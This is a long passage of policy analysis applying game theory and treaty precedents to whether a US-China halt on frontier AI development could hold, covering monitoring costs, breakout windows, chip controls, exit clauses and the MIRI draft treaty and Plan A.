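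The halt can hold with only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheater, because that is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. A government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued control more than its rival realised, would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To cut that to 10 per cent, the states would need six times as much monitoring. At the start of the halt, this would reduce each state's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the halt. A government that regards a single successful breakout as intolerable would therefore not accept a halt on these terms, even though the halt is stable in the game.

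### What moves the date

The 18.9-month figure depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below changes only one part of Gan's example, except that the rows on equal rivals also change what counts as a decisive breakout.

| Change | Last month in which the halt holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
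| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months | 10.9 |
| The follower relies less on diffusion (41% of its progress at first) | 2.5 |
| The follower keeps pace by its own research alone | Never holds |
| The rivals are equal and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The rivals are equal and a 6-month lead is decisive | Never holds |
| The leader expects 55% of control after a race | 10.8 |
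| Both sides do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The 31.8 in the second row comes from the example's fixed end date and does not mark when the halt fails. Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months, so from month 31.8 on, a cheat would not have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

The halt is hardest to keep between rivals that are nearly equal. A follower that does most of its own research does not slow down as it catches up, so catching up takes little longer than its original lag. If it also matches the leader's computing power, it catches up in 4.4 months, and the halt cannot begin because that is shorter than the critical window. Halving the cost of monitoring cuts that window to 3.45 months, so the halt could begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

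When the rivals are equal, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once, so the response window as defined so far is zero. Gan therefore asks how long a lead has to be before it is decisive. If a six-month lead is decisive, the window is already shorter than the critical 6.89 months on the first day.

The halt also has to end sooner if the two sides have unequal prospects. If the leader expects 55 per cent of control after a race or a completed halt, only 45 per cent is left for the follower, which then gains less by cooperating and more by breaking out. The assumption that the follower's response window stays at 12 months is also doubtful, because the leader's computing power grows too. If that window also shrinks, the halt has to end by month 12.4.

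In the last row, both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it along with the pause. In Gan's simulations, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by 32 per cent. Applying the same cut to the game lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 6.8 per cent and raises C to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting and the states are willing to pay more for monitoring, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than about 27 per cent.

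The overall speed of AI development has little effect on how long the halt lasts. In Gan's scenario, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming the best human experts in every field. If it takes 36 months, the halt lasts until month 19.1 instead of 18.9. The difference is small partly because he keeps the follower's lag and first-day catch-up time the same.

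### When the danger is much greater than the game assumes

The risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent in the game represent what governments believe. The risk from a full-speed race is much higher in Gan's simulations, which he fits to the AI Futures Project's estimates. In them, such a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent after a mutual pause of 12 months and 2.3 per cent after one of 36 months.

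With an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, the leader's threat to restart is no longer credible. Half of strategic control is worth 2 if catastrophe is avoided, so its expected value is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 in extra development costs from restarting. The leader would rather wait, and a follower that knows this can cheat without fear of a response.

Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly. In the model, a year of research at the normal rate reduces the danger at every later capability level to about 36 per cent of what it was. The threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the shrinking window ends the agreement in month 10.4, so the agreement can hold only between those two points.

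The states would have to get through the first six months without a credible threat. Fear of a catastrophe from its own secret programme might be enough to stop a government from cheating. With Gan's other values and a 2.3 per cent risk under the pause, cheating is tempting only if a lone breakout carries less than about a 29 per cent chance of catastrophe. A government that thought the chance was higher would keep the halt even without monitoring.

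Assuming less danger does not solve the problem. When Gan lowers the assumed risk of a full-speed takeoff from 75 to 25 per cent, the threat is credible from the first day, but each state gains too little from the halt to justify much monitoring. The agreement lasts until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

A mutual halt that ends within a year also reduces risk only slightly more than a pause by the leader alone. In the simulations, a 12-month pause by the leader reduces the risk to 29 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for a mutual pause of that length. A mutual pause does preserve the leader's lead and can last longer, but the large reductions in risk come in the second and third years, which are the hardest to sustain.

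They also assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If the other country's programme also runs to completion, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a risk of 79 per cent instead of 7 per cent.

### Whether computing power is growing that fast

Gan's six-month doubling time means that computing power quadruples every year. Estimates of global growth are lower. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. In a *Data Insights* entry of 29 October 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter, as distinct from the total installed, doubles every nine months. It finds that these additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If they keep growing at a steady rate, the total will eventually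 grow at that rate too.

For equal rivals, Gan gives a formula that makes it possible to try these rates. If a 12-month lead is decisive, the halt lasts until month

(1/γ) × ln[(e^(12γ) − 1)/(e^(6.89γ) − 1)],

where γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, half that of computing power.

| Computing power doubles every | Last month in which the halt holds |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.8 |
| 6 months (Gan) | 12.4 |
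| 7 months | 13.9 |
| 9 months | 17.1 |

Using the slowest of the current estimates would therefore add nearly five months.

World totals may be the wrong measure, though. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, but expects their growth to depend more on total chip production once they use a larger share of it. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. A halt could also change the trend in two ways that Gan's model leaves out. Companies that can't train larger models might order fewer chips, or governments might stockpile chips in case the halt collapses.

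### What better algorithms would do

Better algorithms would shorten the response window further. Suppose they double what each chip can achieve every year, on top of the nine-month doubling in computing power. Effective computing power then grows about fivefold a year, and the last date for equal rivals moves from month 17.1 to month 11.0. This rate of algorithmic progress is only an illustration, but it more than cancels the benefit of slower hardware growth.

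Recent models suggest there is still room for such gains. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and attributes this to better selection of training data and pruning. The smaller model did not necessarily take 90 times less computing power to train, and it may not equal Grok 4 at everything.

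Gains of this kind might continue during a halt. The AI Futures Project warns that even if companies had to spend all their computing power on serving customers, people could make existing models cheaper to run. Companies might also stockpile training data. A halt that restricts only training would allow much of this.

### How close China is

The six-month lag in Gan's example is close to the measured gap. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This gap is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. But the comparison uses released models, and either side may have better unreleased ones.

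Other measures make the gap look smaller. The Next Web (2026) reports that the best American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. On the usual reading of such scores, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. The scores are weak evidence of how long a secret programme would take to catch up, since two models can write equally pleasing answers and still differ greatly in their ability to do AI research.

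Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may speed up diffusion. Epoch AI estimates that they have trailed the best closed models by only four months on average since January 2026. A follower could study them during a halt without stealing anything.

The response window depends on computing power as well as the lag in months. Under Gan's formula, assuming no diffusion, a halt can begin with a seven-month lag only if the follower has at most about 46 per cent of the leader's research computing. With a four-month lag, the limit is about 18 per cent.

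China's own chip production is well below either figure. A report in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. But China also uses foreign chips, and Epoch AI finds trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. Huawei's output is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power a secret Chinese programme could use.

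If China's computing power grows more slowly than America's, the leader has somewhat more time. When Gan halves the growth of the follower's research capacity, the follower's first-day catch-up time rises from 12 months to 13.3. Halving diffusion raises it to 14.9 months, so protecting algorithms and models may matter more to the United States than slowing the growth of China's chip supply.

The data suggest that Gan's rate of hardware growth is somewhat fast and his six-month lag is reasonable, but there is no good measurement of diffusion. The data also describe AI that can't yet automate machine-learning engineering, while Gan's halt begins when it can. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give median dates from 2027 to 2030 for a similar milestone, and both the growth rates and the lag could be very different by then.

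### How growth changes the payoffs

Gan keeps the four payoffs fixed while computing power grows, which isn't very realistic. A cheater who broke out with more chips could get further ahead, which would raise T. If T rose from 3.2 to 3.7, the critical window would lengthen to 10.6 months and the halt would end around month 5.

A resumed race might also become more dangerous. The AI Futures Project calls the unused computing power that builds up under an international agreement "dry tinder", because it could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends. This danger can help the halt last. If R fell from 1.0 to 0.7, the states would have more to lose from a race and would pay for more monitoring, and the halt would last beyond month 24. But if R fell below 0.6, restarting the race would be worse than waiting, so the threat to restart would no longer deter anyone. Safety research during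 the halt, by contrast, raises R.

The result in the example may be most sensitive to C, the value of the halt. If C were 2.25 instead of 2.5, the critical window would be 12.2 months, so the halt could not begin.

Gan's game covers one review date, and C is the value of a pause that continues to the end. But in the same example, the states refuse to continue after month 18.9. A government that expected this would value the halt less from the start, which could end the halt sooner or prevent the agreement altogether. However, governments that expected to renew the agreement many times would have more future cooperation to protect. Gan leaves out renewal but says it could make an agreement easier.

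The game also assumes that monitoring never produces a false accusation. False findings could end a halt that every state was honoring, as they did in the earlier examples, and would make each unit of monitoring less useful. The cost of monitoring, η, covers resources but not the risk of inspectors learning secrets. If a government had the fears about secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe, η would need to be higher, and the halt fails on its first day if η is above 47.

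Gan also counts a breakout as successful once the follower overtakes the frozen leader, even though the leader still finishes first in his simulation. Accepting the 18.9-month figure therefore means accepting that being ahead for a few months would be very valuable. If only finishing first matters, the shrinking catch-up time is much less of a threat.

### What the study of shifting power adds

Powell (2006), in an article on the causes of war, argues that changing power can break a bargain. The article considers two states that divide something valuable in every period, where either can fight for all of it. Fighting destroys part of the value, so both would always prefer some peaceful division. They fight anyway if power will shift from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets as much as it could secure by fighting.

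Suppose war destroys 20 per cent of the value, and a rising state's chance of winning is about to increase from 30 to 60 per cent. The declining state can fight now and expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 per period. If it waits, the rising state can later demand 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, leaving it 0.52. A patient declining state therefore attacks. The rising state would promise it more than 0.56 to prevent the war, but nobody could hold the rising state to that promise once it was stronger. If the rising state's chance of winning were going to rise only to 50 per cent, the declining state could expect 0.60 by waiting and would not attack.

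In Gan's halt, neither side's visible capability changes, but the follower could catch up increasingly fast if it cheated. This puts the leader in a similar position to Powell's declining state, because its security will be worse next year than it is now. It might therefore restart while it still has a comfortable response window. Gan's game considers each review date separately, so it leaves out this reason to quit early.

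Powell also describes a problem that more closely resembles the rising cost of monitoring. A state may be able to deter its rival forever, yet prefer war because deterrence costs too much. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. The United States paid for deterrence for decades without going to war with the Soviet Union or becoming a dictatorship. This is some reason to doubt that governments would abandon a halt as soon as monitoring cost more than an economist's estimate of its value.

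Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, replies that states can negotiate over the sources of power as well as whatever is in dispute. In his basic model, where each state knows the other's strength, states that can do this never fight, however large or fast the coming shift in power. His examples are demilitarised zones and limits on missiles. The equivalent for AI would be to limit the growth of computing power so that the response window stopped shrinking.

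Chadefaux also gives reasons why such bargains fail, including third parties, domestic politics and states that value the future differently. Chips are a further difficulty because his basic model assumes that the sources of power, such as cannons, have no other use, while the chips that could power a breakout also earn money by serving customers. Limiting them would slow the clock but also reduce C, and in Gan's example the halt fails if C drops from 2.5 to below about 2.26, even with a full 12-month window.

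## Changing the terms so that a failing halt holds

A halt that fails one of these tests might pass it on different terms. The parties can penalise states that stay out, make cheating slower or easier to see, offer a reluctant state something for joining, or change how long the agreement runs. A remedy helps only if it changes the payoff that caused the failure, and it may make the halt fail a test it had passed.

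### When a capable state stays out

In the earlier game with three capable states, each state that halts loses 6 and gives every state 4. Two states halt and get 2 each, while the third gets 8 outside and would get only 6 by joining. A penalty of more than 2 for staying out would make joining the better choice. With a rivalry term of 1, the third state gets 10 outside, so the penalty must be more than 4.

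A penalty can also bring in a government that sees too little danger to be persuaded by the threat of a race. Without rivalry, the third government that valued each state's restraint at only 1 would get 2 outside the halt and −3 inside, so a penalty above 5 would bring it in. Once inside, it would still prefer a race to the halt, so the members would also have to be ready to penalize it for cheating.

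In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) estimated how such penalties could affect climate policy. Each member of his club keeps its carbon price at or above an agreed level and charges the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. His model has 15 regions, and a club counts as stable only if no group of regions would gain by changing their membership together.

| Target carbon price per ton | Penalty tariff | Regions that join |
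|---|---|---|
| Any | None | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 10% | Fewer than 15 |

With a $25 price, a 3 per cent tariff is enough to secure all the possible gain from cooperation. If the other rich countries were already members, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining a club with no tariff, and gain $44.1 billion by joining one with a 4 per cent tariff.

Tariffs are a believable threat because, in the model, a small tariff benefits the country that imposes it, whereas the sanctions considered earlier harm the country that imposes them. But Nordhaus assumes that non-members do not retaliate, and he wants trade law changed to forbid retaliation. A large country might ignore such a law.

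The tariffs also work badly if the club's target carbon price is too high. With a target of $100 a ton, most regions would rather pay a moderate tariff than join. The club then has so few members that its tariffs do little harm to outsiders, and the world's average carbon price can end up lower than with a $50 target.

The Montreal Protocol uses trade similarly. Article 4 generally bars members from trading ozone-depleting substances with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. According to Nordhaus, Barrett's review of treaties found very few that substantially increased countries' efforts on a global problem, and those few included outside penalties. The protocol's members also helped developing countries pay for substitutes, so the trade rules do not fully explain its near-universal membership.

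### Cutting off chips and cloud computing

Members of an AI halt could refuse to sell advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to a hold-out, and their cloud companies could close its accounts. This would lower the hold-out's payoff from staying outside and slow its frontier work, which would reduce the rivalry term for the members.

That second benefit matters for whether the threat of a chip ban is credible, because members lose sales by imposing a ban, whereas they earn revenue from a tariff. With a rivalry term of 1, each of two members loses 1 per period to the hold-out. If a ban halves the term, each saves 0.5 per period. A member that loses 0.3 in sales would impose the ban, but a chip exporter that loses 1 would not, unless the other members compensated it. Few governments control the chip supply, so only those few have to agree to the ban, but any one of them could defeat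 it by continuing to sell.

Withholding cloud access is a more convenient penalty than withholding chips. A provider can cut off a state's access at once and restore it when the state joins, whereas chips already sold keep working for years.

Neither penalty has much effect on a state that makes its own chips. Suppose a complete cut-off lowers the payoff of a state that imports all its chips by 6 per period, and proportionately less if the state makes some at home. With a rivalry term of 1, the penalty stops working once the state can make a third of what it needs. Aarne and Petrie observe that no country yet has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and suggest that states could deliberately keep production divided.

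The penalty therefore works better against a third or fourth AI power that depends on imports than against China. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, so it has less left to threaten. Offering to lift some of those restrictions if China joins might work better, though it would give China more computing power to use if it later broke out of the halt.

Smaller powers might accept lighter obligations. Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, adds a second tier to Nordhaus's scheme. Members of this tier avoid the tariff by matching a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price. In the stable outcome, the first tier is the United States and the European Union, and worldwide emissions cuts are four and a half times what they would be without coordination. An AI agreement could copy this only if the lighter tier, like any looser cap, still kept states below the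 capability trigger.

### Paying a hold-out, or refusing to start without it

Members can also pay other states to join. In the three-state game without rivalry, the third state loses 2 by joining, while the other two gain 4 each, so they can compensate it and still come out ahead.

Nordhaus leaves such payments out of his club because they invite endless renegotiation. Suppose three regions share a gain of 300 equally, but any two of them can agree to change the split. Two regions can then take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can offer one of them a better deal, and so on. A halt between two states avoids this problem because neither has another possible partner. A halt among three states also avoids it if all three must agree.

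A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough states have ratified it, and it requires no payment. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled substances. An AI treaty could set its minimum in computing power, so that ratifications by countries without a frontier laboratory would not bring it into force.

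If a treaty takes effect only when all three capable states join, a state that stays out cannot expect to free-ride on the others' halt. However, it has to believe that the other two would go without a halt if it refused to join. If they could get 2 each from a new treaty between themselves, they would be tempted to drop the clause requiring all three. With a rivalry term of 3, they would lose by halting as a pair, so they would have no reason to drop it. The clause is credible when the other states would not gain from halting without the missing state, but it then also gives that state a veto.

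Heal (1994), *Formation of International Environmental Agreements*, finds that coalitions above a minimum size can, under certain conditions, resist free-riding if cutting emissions involves fixed costs or if one country's cuts reinforce another's. A shared inspection agency for an AI halt would have fixed costs, and each new member would reduce what the others pay.

### When cheating pays

If a cheat can build up a lead before the others notice, the parties can try to slow the violation or make it visible sooner. Aarne and Petrie propose AI chips that each work with a security processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. They compare two agreements that could use them:

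- In a verification agreement, the chips provide reliable evidence of what they have been doing, but states can still break the rules.
- In a ruleset agreement, the chips refuse forbidden work, and accept new rules only if all or most of the parties have signed them.

Aarne and Petrie judge these agreements by how likely the first state to defect would be to win the resulting race. They value a mutual halt at 1, and both a lost race and a catastrophe at 0. Cheating does not pay if

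value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × defector's chance of winning < 1.

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe in a race | The halt holds if the defector's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 10% | 22% |

The top row has the values that Aarne and Petrie consider reasonable. In the bottom row, the government wants victory so badly that the halt fails even if the others respond fast enough to leave the defector only an even chance of winning, so hardware cannot make the halt hold. Aarne and Petrie also concede that states would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which can make racing more tempting than their formula implies.

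Aarne and Petrie think a verification agreement would probably be more stable than a ruleset, although a ruleset looks safer because it blocks violations directly. Members of a verification agreement can respond as soon as they detect a breach. Under a ruleset, a state that got around the restrictions could train freely while its rivals' chips stayed restricted.

For example, suppose the first defector would win 55 per cent of the time under a verification agreement and 85 per cent under a ruleset. With the values in the top row, the halt is worth 1, while cheating is worth 0.74 under the verification agreement and 1.15 under the ruleset.

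But the defector first has to find a flaw in the chips. If it has a 30 per cent chance of finding one and loses nothing by trying, trying is worth 0.3 × 1.15 + 0.7 × 1, or about 1.04, so it tries. If the others would discover a failed attempt and start an even race, which is worth 0.68, trying is worth 0.82. Under a ruleset, intelligence agencies therefore need to look for attempts to break the chips as well as for secret training.

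A ruleset would be the better choice if a breach lasting a few hours could be decisive, because nobody could respond to a warning in time. Aarne and Petrie do not think so short a breach could plausibly be decisive at present.

The hardware adds to the cost of every chip. If two blocs do not trust each other's designs, each can supply its own security processor, which raises the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent in Aarne and Petrie's example. Inspectors would also have to test finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. Older chips would remain a problem because a state could collect them for a secret project.

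States can also invest in equipment that makes cheating less profitable. In *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2019) study countries that are too impatient to sustain an ideal climate agreement. They find that these countries do best to over-invest in clean technology, which reduces the temptation to pollute, and to under-invest in technology that makes polluting more profitable.

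The AI equivalent might be data centres that can run finished models but are poor at training new ones. If these lowered T from 5 to 4 in the running example, the critical discount factor would fall from 0.5 to 0.33. If they also served customers less well and lowered C from 3 to 2.5, the critical discount factor would return to 0.5, and the investment would not have made the halt any easier to sustain.

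Battaglini and Harstad (2020), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, argue that politicians facing re-election are tempted to rely too much on technology, rather than sanctions, to make compliance credible. Their evidence is preliminary, but a government that welcomes new chips but resists every penalty deserves some suspicion.

### When the laggard has no reason to stop

A state that is behind may prefer a race over a halt that keeps it in second place. Suppose it values a mutual halt at 0.5 per period and a mutual race at 1, with T at 5 as before. Threatening it with a race then cannot make it comply.

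The leader could offer the laggard technology that falls below the capability trigger, such as medical or industrial AI. If this is worth 2 per period, the laggard's C rises to 2.5. Its T rises to 7, because a laggard that cheats in secret keeps receiving the technology until it is caught. The critical discount factor is then 4.5/6, or 0.75, which a fairly patient laggard would meet. If sharing lowers the leader's payoff by 0.5 per period, the leader's critical discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.57.

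*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a similar bargain and compares it to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In each period, a leader and a laggard choose whether to do research. Each discovery brings immediate benefits and might turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. Research can also cause accidents that harm both sides.

Under their pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either breaks the pact, both go back to what they would do without it, which in the case below is to race.

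In this case, research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative AI.

| Leader's advantage | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Prefers to race | Willing to share | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Willing to stop | Willing to share | Pact holds |
| 3 or more | Willing to stop | Prefers not to share | Race |

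A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of overtaking the leader to give up, while a laggard three behind is too small a threat for the leader to want a deal. With other values the workable range can be wider, and if the immediate benefits of research are small enough, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race. A lead of two discoveries equals about five periods of research on average, but nobody knows how long a period would be in reality, so the result cannot be compared with America's lead of about seven months.

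Higher stakes can make the pact easier to sustain. In the example, the side that loses the race loses 4 per period. If it lost only 1, the laggard would stop whatever the size of the gap, but the leader would have so little to fear that it would never share.

Stafford and Trager also find cases in which sharing works but paying money does not. When the leader pays with money, its technological lead keeps growing, and it stops paying once the laggard is too far behind to race. The laggard foresees this and races while it still can. A single payment in advance also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

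In a mutual halt the leader stops as well, whereas in this pact Stafford and Trager's leader continues until it has transformative AI. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that a total ban may be better for the most dangerous technologies. If both sides stop, the gap stays the same without any sharing and the laggard can still threaten to resume, so regular payments might work after all.

Payments might be safer than sharing. In Gan's model, the follower gets most of its early progress from the leader's ideas, so teaching it better research methods would shorten the response window. The leader could instead give the follower online access to finished systems, without handing over the models, and cut off that access if the follower cheated.

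The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives this approach some support. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Other countries objected to a permanent division between states with the bomb and states without it, and the final treaty included a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could make nuclear weapons and only nine have them, though alliances also explain some of the restraint. In some studies they cite, countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. An AI leader would run the same risk if it shared anything useful for frontier training.

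### When the halt cannot last

On Gan's main figures, a halt stops holding after 18.9 months. Cheaper monitoring and matched safety research can extend that period. The parties could also agree to a halt of fixed length and decide later whether to renew it, which would let them revise the terms before the halt failed.

A fixed term brings back the last-round problem unless states expect renewal. In the running example, with yearly periods and δ = 0.9, a one-year agreement holds only if each state thinks renewal is at least 56 per cent likely every time. A five-year agreement is hardest to sustain in its last year, but even then a 23 per cent chance of renewal is enough, because renewal would bring five more years of halting. Shorter terms are easier to revise, but they depend more on states expecting the halt to continue.

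The length of an agreement can also affect who joins. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) studies countries that both pollute and invest in clean technology. If a treaty covers pollution but not investment, these countries face what economists call a hold-up problem. They invest little when a new negotiation is close, because a country with plenty of clean technology can expect the others to demand larger cuts from it, and so gains less from having invested.

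This makes a short agreement a useful threat. In *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, Harstad explains that if an expected member stays away, the others can sign for just one period and wait for it to return. Investment then falls, which hurts the absent country too.

Suppose five states expect a lasting agreement worth 10 per period to each, and one refuses to join. The other four can sign a lasting agreement worth 7 per period, or take 4 for one period and then 10 with all five. They prefer the short agreement if δ is above 0.5. If the absent state gets 12 per period from a lasting agreement among the others but only 6 while the short one runs, it does better to join and get 10. (These numbers are illustrative.)

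The threat disappears if the treaty also specifies investment, because a short agreement then does no damage. Battaglini and Harstad find that most countries stay out in that case. Eichner shows that if countries can cheaply install clean technology that works without a long delay, the hold-up problem becomes irrelevant and large coalitions are no longer possible. In the example, the absent state would stay away if it could get 11 during the short agreement.

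The closest AI equivalent would be work that is useful only in a long halt, such as safety research or better inspection hardware. States that expected the halt to end soon would do less of this work, which would also hurt a hold-out that feared losing control of AI. But a hold-out that wanted to win the race might welcome a short halt. The members might also be too afraid of a resumed race to risk a short halt.

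### Leaving the agreement

Finke's survey found that earlier treaties have rules for a member that wants to leave, but set no specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has done its job. For AI, Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. If the parties could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

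A fixed date is easy to verify, but Finke warns that developers who expected the agreement to expire could prepare for a rush. Finke's five-year term is also more than three times as long as Gan's halt. If Gan's inputs are roughly right, the parties would need to review monitoring and limits on computing power several times before the term ended.

Finke bases his four-month notice period on the fear that a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, could obtain enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and start building a data centre. Members that gave notice at once would want to be free to train by the time the data centre was ready. Construction could take as little as four months, although the fastest data centre planned at gigawatt scale would take 12.

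In a study Finke cites, about 28 per cent of 86 international agreements had shorter notice periods. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed withdrawal on three months' notice, while the Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice. Finke would omit the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

### When remedies conflict

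A short notice period for leaving attracts members but gives the others less warning. Suppose joining is worth 3 to a state, ignoring the risk of being trapped. The state sees a one-in-four chance that an outsider will catch up, after which it would lose 8 for each year it had to wait to leave. Each year of notice therefore carries an expected loss of 2, so the state will accept up to 18 months. If the other members need six months to restart their own training, any notice period from six to 18 months suits everyone, and Finke's four months is too short. If the state would instead lose 32 for each year of waiting, it will accept at most four and a half months, so no notice period suits everyone.

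The others could solve this by restarting faster. Gan considers delays of one or two months, which would make four months' notice more than enough. But a state that can restart in a month has kept its chips, staff and data ready, which also makes it easier to break out.

A long notice period may also encourage cheating. A government that wants to train now and faces an 18-month wait could start in secret, and give notice only if it expected to be caught. Hardware that enforces the rules could prevent secret training, but it would also slow down a government that left openly. Finke thinks a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty, and some governments would refuse to install such hardware because they would lose too much sovereignty.

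Penalties on hold-outs can also undermine hardware controls. A state cut off from the members' chips has more reason to build its own, without any security processor. If it later joined, its unrestricted chips would be the hardest to inspect. Selling it restricted chips from the start would preserve some control but give it less reason to join.

Committing every member to the same safety research extends the halt in Gan's example, but it may weaken the threat of a short agreement. Battaglini and Harstad's threat works because the treaty lets each country decide how much to invest. If the members guaranteed the research even in a short halt, a state that stayed out would still benefit from the research.

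## Two proposed halts put through the tests

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and the AI Futures Project have each described in some detail how the United States and China might restrain AI together. MIRI's draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues. It would stop frontier development soon, perhaps for decades. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), would let AI advance under joint supervision and later halt development for five years.

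### The MIRI draft

The MIRI draft limits training by the number of calculations in a run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of older models above 10²³. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and may use only methods from an approved list. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will do before training it. A FLOP limit at least gives members an exact line, which made restraint much easier in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, though the danger may begin above or below it.

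Members would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared, monitored data centre within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach the amount of computation that requires approval, and two years to reach the amount that is banned. Inspectors would also track new chips from factory to data centre.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. Members would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work.

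The United States and China would start as the only members of an Executive Council, each with a veto. States could enter the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding stricter terms as political support grew. Scher and colleagues also consider moving chips in stages, with states declaring the largest sites in the first ten days and smaller ones later, but acknowledge that this gives states more chances to hide chips.

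Two members would not be enough for long, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the next-closest country would catch up in a couple of years if nobody enforced the halt worldwide. The draft therefore lets members own and run AI chips under supervision, and normally bars sales of chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders. Taiwan, whose political status is delicate, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

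Under the MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposal, any state that moves towards superintelligence, member or not, would face sanctions, then cyber operations, then the seizure or disabling of its hardware. A member that withdraws would have to help neutralise its own large clusters for 12 months. This requirement protects the other members, but it makes open withdrawal so unattractive that a state with doubts has more reason to cheat secretly or never join.

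### Plan A

The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but does not predict that it will happen. In Gan's summary, the two governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal.

*Executive summary*, a reader's account of the plan, also describes a pause on all new training runs while governments negotiate. Training then resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give access to their models. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the basic bargain as arms control, in which each country can take time over safety without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

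The plan's main deterrent is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". In an example from Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, close to China's border, and its chips stop running if China stops sending them regular encrypted messages. China would have to give the United States similar control over China's chips.

### The results side by side

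Each entry in the table ends with its basis: a claim by the proposers, a model, or a judgment based on the tests in earlier sections.

| Test | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | The United States, China and the main chip suppliers, then nearly everyone (claim) | The United States and China, with the rest of the world following (claim) |
| What a cheater gains | Little at first, more if algorithms keep improving (judgment) | A short path from expert-level AI to superintelligence (judgment) |
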